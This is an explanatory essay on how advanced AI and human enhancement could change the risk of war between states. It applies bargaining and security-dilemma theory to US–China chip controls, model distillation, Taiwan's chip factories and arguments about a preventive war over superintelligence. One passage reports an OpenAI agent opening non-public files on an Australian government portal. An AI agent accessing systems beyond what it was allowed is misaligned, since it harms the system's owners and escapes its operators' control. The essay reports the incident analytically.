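# Advanced AI, human enhancement and the risk of war between states

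## How a new technology can change the risk of war

States compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and, on a much smaller scale, over drugs, devices and genetic changes that improve human abilities. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this competition makes war between states more likely. Much of the disagreement depends on older ideas about why wars happen, which scholars of international relations developed with railways, battleships and nuclear missiles in mind.

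The word "AI" has no settled meaning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, applies it to tasks done by machines that people used to think required human intelligence. It adds that the boundary keeps moving; winning at chess, for example, was considered a sign of intelligence until a program did it. Advanced AI means systems at or beyond the current frontier, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Military AI is AI that armed forces use, from software that sorts intelligence reports to autonomous weapons, and much of it is well behind the frontier. Human enhancement means using drugs, devices or genetic changes to raise abilities above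 the normal healthy range, so it includes giving a healthy soldier night vision but not restoring a wounded soldier's eyesight.

### Why states do not simply settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both sides know that war destroys lives and property. Whatever division of territory or influence a war would end in, the two governments could have agreed on it beforehand and avoided the destruction. An explanation of a war must therefore include why the two sides failed to reach a deal, as well as why they wanted what they fought over. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom make the same point about the balance of power, the distribution of resources and contested territory, none of which explains a war by itself.

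In a simple example, states A and B dispute something worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 40 to each side (half of 100, minus 10), so each will accept any settlement that gives it at least 40. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is therefore better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. The range widens as the cost of war rises. In Fearon's own illustration, war costs each side 20, so each side's minimum is 30 and the range is 30–70.

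In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and the costs of war as a share of the stake are *a* for A and *b* for B, both states prefer a deal to war when it gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, which does not depend on *p*, so in this model a technology does not cause a war merely by making one state stronger. Suppose the costs of war are 10 per cent of the stake for each side, and a new weapon raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, as both governments know. The range moves from 40–60 to 60–80 per cent. B has to concede more, and its leaders will resent it, but a deal that both prefer to war still exists.

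The result assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker and that there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it exactly. It also assumes that leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to an even split, and that the states can divide the stake. Some stakes seem indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon argues that states can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues, and that where they cannot, domestic politics is a likelier obstacle than the nature of the issue.

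### Secrets, and why states keep them

Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. Suppose A has secretly built a weapon that leads it to rate its chances of winning at 80 per cent. It now expects 70 from a war (80 minus 10) and will demand at least that. B has not heard of the weapon, still believes the odds are even, and will concede at most 60. No split is acceptable to both. If A is right, any split giving A between 70 and 90 would be better than war for both sides, but B has no way of knowing that.

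No split is acceptable to both sides when their combined optimism exceeds the combined cost of fighting. Here their estimates of winning add up to 130 per cent, 30 points above the possible total, while the costs add up to only 20. If war had cost each side 20, both would still have accepted any split between 60 and 70, even with the same estimates.

A could tell B about the weapon, but Fearon devotes much of his argument to why this often fails. A government that gains from looking strong will claim to be strong whether or not it is, so its rival discounts the claim. Proving the claim may also reveal the plan that the government's strength depends on.

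He uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved in a decade of reform. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

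Because leaders can easily bluff with words, they signal their intentions by mobilising troops, signing alliances or taking public positions that would be embarrassing to abandon. Such signals can persuade because a bluffing government would hesitate to send them. They also create a real danger of war, which is much of the reason they are persuasive.

Uncertainty about resolve can lead to war, just as uncertainty about strength can. Two governments, A and B, may fully agree on who would win and still fight, because A does not know how much B minds the losses a war would bring. A larger demand gains A more if B gives way, but it also makes B more likely to fight. Unless A's own losses from war would be large, its best demand carries some chance of war. A cannot learn B's resolve by asking, because B has good reason to say it would fight even if it would not.

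### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even states with no secrets from each other may fail to reach a peaceful deal because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. This is called a commitment problem. States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, a condition that international relations scholars call anarchy. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can credibly promise not to.

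Between states, the equivalent is a military technology that gives an advantage to whoever attacks first. If war again costs A and B 10 each, and the side that strikes first wins 65 per cent of the time, striking first is worth 55 to either state. A settlement that removes the temptation to attack would have to give each state at least 55, a total of 110, but there is only 100 to share. If the first striker won just 55 per cent of the time, each state would need only 45, and any split that gave each between 45 and 55 would hold.

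Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but he does not find that even they concluded war was unavoidable whatever the diplomats arranged. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, which makes every other obstacle to a deal harder to overcome.

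A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. It launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plans to strike. Public debate often confuses the two. Preventive attacks arise from a commitment problem. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have little reason to keep that promise once it is strong. A declining state that expects a large enough shift in power may therefore prefer to fight now. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it does not fear an invasion. He considers preventive motives more common and more important in history than preemptive ones.

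A similar problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed, though both sides would have liked to avoid it. Advanced computing chips might create the same problem if a concession over chips today made the other side stronger in the next dispute.

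### Security dilemmas and arms races

Fearon's model starts with two states that already want the same thing, but states can also become enemies without such a dispute. Jervis (1978) gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A security dilemma exists when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

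The severity of the dilemma depends largely on what Jervis calls the offence-defence balance. The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis divides the balance into two questions, one about money and one about timing.

The question of money is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. If 50 cents is enough, a build-up of 100 calls for an answer of 50, which calls for an answer of 25 at most, and the sequence dies out. If the answer costs $1.20, the sequence runs 100, 120, 144 and keeps growing. (The figures are only illustrative; the reasoning is Jervis's.)

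This feedback makes a rivalry an arms race. Adversaries in an arms race build up their arms quickly, each largely in response to the other. High military spending on both sides is not enough, and a contest between companies for customers does not count either. Jervis gives missile submarines as a case where the feedback could stop. One side's submarine-launched missiles do not threaten the other side's, so each government can decide how many it needs without counting its rival's. He also reports the objection that a visible lead in numbers might still bring political gains, in which case the race would continue for prestige. An arms race also changes Fearon's arithmetic. Lecture notes titled *The Causes of War* list the "costs of peace" among the mechanisms that can lead rational states to fight, because peace that requires heavy arming year after year saves less than the simple example suggests.

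The question of timing is whether a state does better to strike or to wait, given the forces each side already has. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Nuclear weapons brought about this condition even though no army can protect its cities from them. A state with a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, can make any attack on it suicidal. Jervis argues that the result is equivalent to a strong defence, since both sides can be secure at once and neither has a reason to strike first. By the same logic, a technology that put the retaliatory force at risk, for instance by making missile submarines easier to find, would weaken crisis stability even if its owner wanted it only for protection.

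Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can be as dangerous as the actual balance between them. Most European decision-makers before 1914 expected the next war to be short, to bring fairly light losses and to favour the attacker. Jervis connects that belief to sharp increases in arms, the search for permanent allies and the rush to move first once war looked likely. In the war itself, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Experts were badly wrong about rifles and railways, so their forecasts for weapons that no army has yet used in a major war deserve some caution.

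The risk of war also depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Fortifications are the clearest case because they cannot cross a border. Anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify because they can defend a country or cover an attack, and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on them for cover. Software is harder still, because a program that finds weaknesses in computer networks is useful both to people who repair networks and to people who break into them.

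Fearon argues that the security dilemma explains why states fear each other and arm, but usually not why two frightened states cannot strike a bargain. He also points out that "offensive advantage" can mean several different things. Better odds for the attacker narrow the bargaining range. A technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, may widen it, because leaders who care most about survival will find war less attractive. So we cannot tell whether a new weapon makes war more likely just from knowing that it "favours the offence".

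### Error, misjudgement and leaders who do not pay

The argument so far assumes competent leaders who weigh the whole cost of war to their country. Fearon makes this assumption to see what follows from it and does not claim that it is true. Soldiers and civilians bear most of the suffering, while the people who order a war may gain from it. In the example, if A's ruler bears none of the cost of 10, the least that A will accept rises from 40 to 50. If war would also bring the ruler a private benefit worth 15, such as a firmer hold on office, that minimum rises to 65, which is more than B will concede, so no deal is possible.

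Leaders also misjudge how a war would go. War is too complicated for anyone to work through fully, so two general staffs with the same facts can reach different forecasts. Fearon suspects that this may be a more important source of disagreement about strength than secret information is. If secrets were the main source, diplomatic records should show leaders lowering their own estimates of victory when a rival refused to back down, but he knew of no clear example. Leaders can misread motives too. Jervis observes that states tend to underestimate how threatening they look, so they can mistake a frightened neighbour's rearmament for aggression.

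Some dangers arise even when no state decides to go to war. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows in ways that neither side intended. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an American nuclear attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking, would make an officer in his position more likely to trust the warning.

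None of these causes allows anyone to predict a particular war. States always have secrets and have no authority above them to enforce agreements, yet most disputes end without fighting. Fearon accepts that constant conditions cannot explain why one dispute turns violent and another does not. Erik Gartzke goes further in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is almost like explaining why a coin landed heads. One can still reasonably ask whether a technology makes war more or less likely.

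### How AI and enhancement could act on these causes

Advanced AI could create a commitment problem if governments came to expect the leading state to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. It could also add to private information, because outsiders cannot easily tell what a system inside a rival's data centre can do. Military AI could change the reward for striking first and shorten the time for decisions, which would make errors more likely, although better surveillance and analysis might also correct some of the misjudgements that lead to war. Human enhancement could shift military strength in ways that a rival finds hard to observe, though probably more slowly than AI would. It could also improve or impair the judgement of the soldiers and leaders who use it.

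## What states already dispute over AI and enhancement

The biggest dispute between states over AI concerns chips. The United States limits which ones China can buy or rent, and China has responded by limiting the minerals that American manufacturers need. American officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. By December 2026, neither government had used force over AI. Disputes over human enhancement are much smaller, and most concern laboratory equipment and research institutes.

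### Chips and minerals

Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia is the leading supplier. The US government imposed broad limits on China's access to these chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, said it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

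In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened US export controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in products from chips to military equipment, and some are hard to find elsewhere. China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. The US president, Donald Trump, and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, then agreed a truce, and China suspended the ban that November. According to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, the truce rested on a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting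 the minerals.

As long as the United States and China each need what the other sells, a war would cut off supplies to both. In Fearon's model, the more the two sides would lose by fighting, the more settlements they both prefer to war. But both governments are trying to depend less on each other. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months, and Beijing steers its technology companies towards Chinese processors.

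### The licensed sale of H200 processors

In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia processor, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now judge each export application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. The change covered chips with a "total processing performance", the US government's measure of computing power, below 21,000.

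The exporter could ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it shipped to American customers, and it could not delay American orders. An independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. The bureau intended these conditions to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

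By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), the buyers pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted to help domestic chipmakers. It also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, because they had to pass through US territory for Washington to collect its fee.

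Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in revenue from licensed chips of the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It gave no reason, so the halt is weak evidence about either government's policy.

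Beijing's reported worry about chip tampering is a problem of private information. The US government knows whether anyone has altered the chips, but China has little reason to believe its assurances. This distrust could stall even a trade that Washington had approved and Chinese companies wanted, although protecting Chinese chipmakers may have mattered just as much.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from such rentals, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

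On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to restrict the rentals. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, not for systems far better than humans. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. At the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, that is about 570 chips. A data centre abroad that already has its chips installed must also get American permission before it starts providing that much computing power to such companies.

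The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. A dispute between two governments therefore now affects several others, whose data centres need US approval to serve large Chinese customers.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that a spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry asked for talks and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

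By early December China had not carried out the threat. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Xi said that disagreements the two sides could not resolve immediately should be managed "to prevent conflicts from escalating", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Five days later, China's suspension of the minerals ban was about to expire, and China extended it to 10 January 2027 to match a wider truce. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

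Political timing may explain much of this restraint. Xi faces a party leadership congress in 2027 and has reason to want calm before it. Chinese officials also see Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, but his party lost both chambers of Congress in November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. Pressure for stricter enforcement has also grown. After years of denials, Huang acknowledged to two House committees in early December that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Republic World's *'Missed Nvidia for Like 2 Weeks...'*.

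Four years of chip controls have led to bans, counter-bans and bargaining, but no military threats over the chips themselves. This is some evidence against the idea that denying a rival access to AI leads quickly to war. But the record is short, and for most of that time few governments believed that a decisive lead in AI was close.

### Copied models

In distillation, developers ask a strong model many questions and train a second model on its answers. They do not need the first model's code or internal parameters. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

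In April 2026 the US State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about the practice, in a cable that named the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. *'Extraction and distillation'* (Collins, 2026) reports that the cable also laid the groundwork for possible further US government action. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX "at an industrial scale" (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that the copying improved China's military and cyberattack capabilities.

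Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made a similar complaint about seven Chinese laboratories. It said such operations can involve fake accounts and stolen payment cards, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but it can also see who uses its systems. The military claim is harder to assess. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese military researchers trained systems on the outputs of American models. This shows military interest in the method, but not that the six companies were working for the armed forces.

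China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral method that American companies use too. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry also accused Washington of applying a double standard and trying to suppress competition. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. In July Beijing had accused American companies of training their models on Chinese ones, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The ministry's defence of distillation does not address the complaint about fake accounts, which concerns how companies gained access to the models. The American complaint does not show how much of China's progress came from copying.

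If distillation works well, it shortens the leader's lead. That could reassure a rival that fears falling permanently behind and weaken its motive for a preventive attack. Effective distillation also gives the leader a reason to restrict access to its best models.

### Access to models, and an agent in Australia

In June 2026 the US government reportedly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models. Such a suspension takes effect much faster than an export control on chips, because a buyer cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has, while a customer who uses a model over the internet can lose access the same day. A suspension that covers all foreigners also affects allies, and a government that has built a rival's or an ally's model into its own work has to plan for losing it.

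Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computing power can use them to run the model. They raise a different problem because nobody can recall a copy once it has left the country. The Biden administration imposed an export control on the weights of some advanced models, but the November 2026 rule removed it, as Holland & Knight's lawyers note. American export policy therefore now relies more heavily on controlling hardware.

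In the Australian case, an agent built by OpenAI (here, an agent is a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) opened non-public files on a government portal. The dispute was between OpenAI and Australia, and nobody used force. International law normally holds a state responsible for a private company's actions only if the state directed or controlled them, so the US government was not automatically a party.

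Australia and the United States are close allies, so Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack. A similar intrusion into a Chinese or Russian ministry would be more dangerous. Investigators who find a foreign program reading government files may not know at first whether it came from an intelligence service, a criminal or a laboratory's experiment. Beijing or Moscow might also doubt a denial from Washington.

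### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 Iran war. In early March, Amazon Web Services said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage disrupted services for customers in the region.

Iran was then attacking Gulf states with drones and missiles in response to American and Israeli strikes, so it was probably the attacker, though Amazon did not name one in its notice. The motive is less clear. Iranian media said the Bahrain strike was deliberate and that such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. But a government at war has reason to describe a hit as intended, so the claim does not establish that the drones were aimed at the buildings.

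It is also doubtful that AI was the target. These centres host ordinary cloud services, such as those used by banks and shops, along with any AI software that customers run. The war had other causes, so the strikes are not an example of states fighting over AI. They do show that large data centres are vulnerable to fairly cheap weapons.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The claim is far older than the chip industry, but the factories could raise or lower the chance of an attack.

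One argument is that Taiwan's chip factories deter a Chinese invasion. The journalist Craig Addison called the island's chip industry a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that title. China's own manufacturers depend on Taiwanese chips, so a war would damage its economy, and the rest of the world has a strong reason to help Taiwan. Seizing the factories would bring China little benefit, because they need machines, chemicals and software from the United States, Europe and Japan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed strengthening the deterrent with a threat to destroy the factories if China invaded.

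The opposing argument is that export controls reduce what a state would lose if the chip factories were destroyed, because it can no longer buy the best chips. If those chips also power a rival's AI, the state may even gain from the factories' destruction. A Chinese government that expected the United States to win a decisive strategic advantage could see attacking the factories as a way to prevent it.

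In the example from Fearon's model, with China and its opponents in place of A and B, the bargaining range is again 40–60. If each side would also lose 15 from the loss of the factories, on top of the original 10, the range widens to 25–75. This widening is the effect of the silicon shield. If export controls cut China's extra loss to 5, the range narrows to 35–75, which is still wider than it would be without the factories. Being cut off from chips therefore weakens the deterrent but does not by itself give China a reason to attack.

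That changes if China also values the damage to its rival's AI, say at 20. War is then worth 55 to China, more than an even split, and the range becomes 55–75. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it requires concessions, perhaps including access to chips, which Washington might refuse for the same reason Finland refused to cede its islands.

The figures are invented, and nobody knows how Beijing weighs these losses. China still imports many less advanced chips from Taiwan, so its extra loss is well above zero. An attack would also risk war with the United States, and the losses from that war could far exceed any from chips. The deterrent argument seems stronger for now, but it weakens as China makes more of its own chips and as TSMC builds factories in the United States, which reduce the American stake in Taiwan.

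### Export controls on enhancement

The US government has treated some enhancement technology as a security matter since at least 2018, when it listed brain-computer interfaces among the emerging technologies whose export it might control. These devices connect the brain to a machine by recording or stimulating brain activity. In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for public comment on whether to restrict their export and whether they could give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage. Most work on them is medical, such as helping paralysed patients communicate, so broad export controls would also hinder treatment.

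In December 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes on the Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them with American goods. The bureau said they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry". It did not publish evidence that such weapons existed. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American measures unwarranted suppression and said China developed biotechnology for the good of humanity.

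In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of certain laboratory instruments that analyse cells and proteins in great detail. The bureau worried that rivals could use data from these instruments, together with AI, to enhance human performance, develop brain-machine interfaces or possibly make biological weapons. The instruments are standard tools of medical research, so it is hard to tell from a government's purchases what it intends to do with them.

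## The view that a race to superintelligence invites preventive war

The United States and China have so far responded to each other's moves on AI with licences, bans and accusations. Some researchers expect the risk of war to grow sharply if either country seems close to superintelligence. The other government might conclude that it was about to permanently lose the ability to defend itself, and might attack while it still could. Such an attack would be preventive, though several writers who warn of it call it "preemptive".

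The argument depends on a commitment problem and does not require either government to be aggressive or badly informed. States keep many of their promises because a government that breaks a treaty loses trade, allies and the trust it will need next time. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would escape those penalties, because nobody else would be strong enough to impose them. The prospect of meeting again does not help Fearon's gunslingers trust each other either, because the one who is betrayed may not live to retaliate. A leading state could sincerely promise to leave others alone and still not reassure them, because nothing would force it, or its next government, to keep the promise.

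On this view, the weaker state fears what its rival might do with the technology, rather than the technology itself. If the leader could somehow guarantee restraint and share the new wealth, most governments would prefer that to the risk of nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could lower the risk, describes this as a fear of being "trampled". It also notes that writers on the subject disagree widely about how likely preventive war is.

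### Fearon's model of shifting power

In Fearon's simplest example, two states divide a stake once. To study preventive war, he has them divide a stake worth 1 in each of an endless series of periods. Here A is a rising state and B a declining one. In every period A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake from then on. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ in the first period and a higher *p*₂ in every later one. Both states value a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now, and B loses *c* by fighting, whether or not it wins.

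Suppose δ is 0.9 and A's chance of winning now is 50 per cent. A stake of 1 in every period is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. If B fights now, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning that 10, so fighting is worth 5 − *c* to B.

If B keeps the peace, A will use its new strength. From the second period on it will demand *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ), the largest share it can take without driving B to war. The most A can do to make up for this is to let B have the whole stake in the first period. B fights when even that offer is worth less than war:

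(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c* > 1 + δ[1 − *p*₂ − *c*(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives Fearon's condition:

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

If A's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 55 per cent, B can expect 0.05 less of the stake in each later period, a loss worth 0.45 today. A can offset this loss by giving B the whole stake in the first period, which is 0.5 more than B could expect from fighting at even odds. B gains more than it loses, so it does not fight even if war would do it no harm.

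At 58 per cent the later loss is worth 0.72, and A's best offer falls 0.22 short of covering it. Peace spares B the cost of war, *c*, but A knows that B wants to avoid war and raises its later demands accordingly. Those extra demands take 0.9*c* from B in today's terms, so peace saves B only 0.1*c* overall. B therefore fights if 0.1*c* is less than 0.22, that is, if *c* is less than 2.2.

At 60 per cent the same calculation gives a ceiling of 4. Above 60 per cent the formula gives higher ceilings (13 at 70 per cent), but these are wrong because they would require A to demand more than the whole stake. At worst, B receives 1 in the first period and nothing afterwards. It therefore fights only if 5 − *c* is more than 1, and the ceiling stays at 4 even if A is certain to win.

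A cost of 4 is 40 per cent of everything the two states will ever have to divide, so the model can produce very costly wars, but only when power shifts quickly. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent in two equal steps instead of one, B never fights, however low the cost of war, because A can compensate B for each small loss as it happens. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain preemptive attacks and wars over things that are themselves sources of power. This is why people who worry about a war over AI focus so much on how fast a lead could grow.

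Better information would not prevent such a war. In the model, both states know the current and future odds, and B attacks because it knows them. Powell cites Britain in the 1930s as a case where learning more made war more likely. As the British government came to understand Hitler's aims, it grew more certain that it would rather fight than satisfy them.

B also has a commitment problem, because once A is stronger, B would rather give in than fight. If B could commit to fighting later rather than accepting A's growing demands, A could not exploit its new strength, and B would have no reason to attack now.

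### How much worse domination would have to be

The ceiling of 4 makes this model hard to apply to superintelligence. B has as much reason to fight a rival that would win 60 per cent of the time as one that cannot lose, because B can lose the stake only once. If the damage from a war between nuclear powers would exceed 4, B should accept defeat in the dispute.

A state that fears being trampled fears losing more than the stake. Let *L* be the present value of whatever else a dominant A would take from B, such as its independence or the lives of its leaders. Waiting is now worth 1 − *L* to B, and fighting is still worth 5 − *c*, so the ceiling on *c* rises to 4 + *L*. If *c* is 8, war makes sense for B only if *L* is more than 4.

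This assumes that B suffers the further loss only if it waits. If A would also dominate B after defeating it, B has an even chance of suffering *L* when it fights. The ceiling is then 4 + *L*/2, so a war costing 8 makes sense only if *L* exceeds 8.

If war would instead cost 100, or ten times the value of everything in dispute, *L* would have to exceed 96, or 192 if defeat also meant domination. A government would have to fear domination about as much as nuclear war, and perhaps twice as much. Some governments might, since rulers who expect to lose power and perhaps their lives could put *L* very high.

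If B instead launched a limited raid on the rival's data centres, with a direct cost of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of escalating into the war that costs 100, the expected cost would be 11. *L* would then have to exceed only 7, or 14 if failure also leads to domination. But victory in the model wins B the whole stake, whereas a raid would not and might only delay the rival, so the true thresholds would be higher than these.

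All these numbers are invented, but they show that the case for preventive war depends on believing both that domination would be far worse than losing the present dispute and that an attack could stay small. In Fearon's own account, declining states can go to war without such extreme fears. He thinks the United States fought over Kuwait in 1991 to keep Iraq from gaining bargaining power through oil, though it did not expect Iraq ever to invade America.

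### How a race could lead to an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the most detailed case that a race to superintelligence would invite preventive war. They start from the 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States must build superintelligence before China because whoever builds it first will have complete military dominance. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask how China would see an American project if it made the same assumption.

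They think a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. The new system must also undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not defenceless. Fearon doubts that AI could achieve this. If both conditions held, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to see the project as a threat to its existence. Public statements could strengthen that impression. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

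The rival would know that an all-out attack risked its own destruction. But Katzke and Futerman argue that it might expect to contain the conflict if it limited its attack to data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. If such an attack could erase the American lead, the rival's leaders might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Being able to attack without nuclear weapons could make war more likely, because they might expect a milder response.

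Stealing the technology would be a less dangerous way for a rival to catch up, but if its spies can get in, the rival keeps pace and the leading state gains little from the race. Security that keeps the spies out, however, gives the rival more reason to attack. Very tight security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, making it more vulnerable to a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. The leader might keep its project secret, but its energy use, construction, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Finally, the rival might hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race itself. That would require a very close contest, in which the leader would have no time to spare for safety,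 though advocates of a lead promise such time as one of its benefits.

The argument requires a leap in capability that is too fast for rivals to match but that they can foresee early enough to attack. Their warning would probably have to come from the construction of data centres, since satellites can photograph the buildings but cannot show what software they run. Large data centres also serve ordinary customers. A government that attacked on this evidence would be gambling that it had found the right buildings and that the leap was coming.

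In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage expects governments to act on weak evidence of this kind. He argues that commercial and military competition leads each side to assume the worst about the other's progress and aims. A state might attack because it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent or gain an unstoppable cyber weapon. It might also fear a gap in economic growth large enough to change the balance of power without any new weapon.

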